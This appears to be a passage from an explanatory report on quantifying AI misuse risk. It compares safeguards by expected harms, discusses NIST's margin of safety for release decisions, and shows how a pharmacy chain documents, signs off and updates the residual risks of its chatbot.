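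Whether such weak inputs are good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the developer in the example can afford the better filters or a monitoring system that would halve the harms from ordinary answers, but not both. If the added chance of harm is 0.1%, the filters would prevent 0.46 harms a year and the monitoring would prevent 0.10. The filters remain the better choice as long as the added chance is above about 0.022%, so experts who disagree over whether it is 0.05% or 0.5% can still agree on the filters.

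Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument about whole risk models. Two models may give very different totals but still rank the same safeguards in the same order, and many decisions depend on the ranking. But agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence if both models share an assumption, such as that attempts are independent.

The numbers are much less useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If the developer's limit is 0.5 harms a year, changing a single input in the example can put the total at half the limit or ten times the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious, upper-end estimates for release decisions. The objection to quantification is therefore strong against using one total to declare a model safe, but fairly weak against using a range to choose between safeguards. A company that refuses to estimate anything still has to make these decisions,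 and outsiders then have no assumptions to check.

### Stating what remains

Since the estimate will be uncertain, NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the risk the model may pose in use, which can grow as attackers learn more after release. The margin should be larger for severe harms and for uncertain estimates. In the example with the better filters, the total is 0.25, half the limit of 0.5, but it rises to 0.69 if ten times as many people try to get past them. When the remaining risk is too high, NIST tells developers to consider changing or delaying the release.

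The pharmacy chain doesn't need a numerical estimate for most of its residual risks. For example, it can write that a customer can still learn which common medicines cause drowsiness, that the packets carry the same warning, and that refusing the question would keep the warning from drivers. The chief pharmacist then signs and dates the entry. If nobody will sign, the chain needs another control or a narrower chatbot.

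The chain should record the assumptions behind each entry and the evidence for each assumption. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update and that a fixed schedule is not enough. NIST (2026) likewise presents its proof about the limits of guardrails as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

The record also keeps reviews short. If the provider replaces the model, the chain has to repeat its tests for bypasses and wrong doses, but it can keep the list of people at risk. If a manufacturer changes the warning on a packet, the chief pharmacist has to recheck the entry about drowsiness, but the chain doesn't need to retest the filters.
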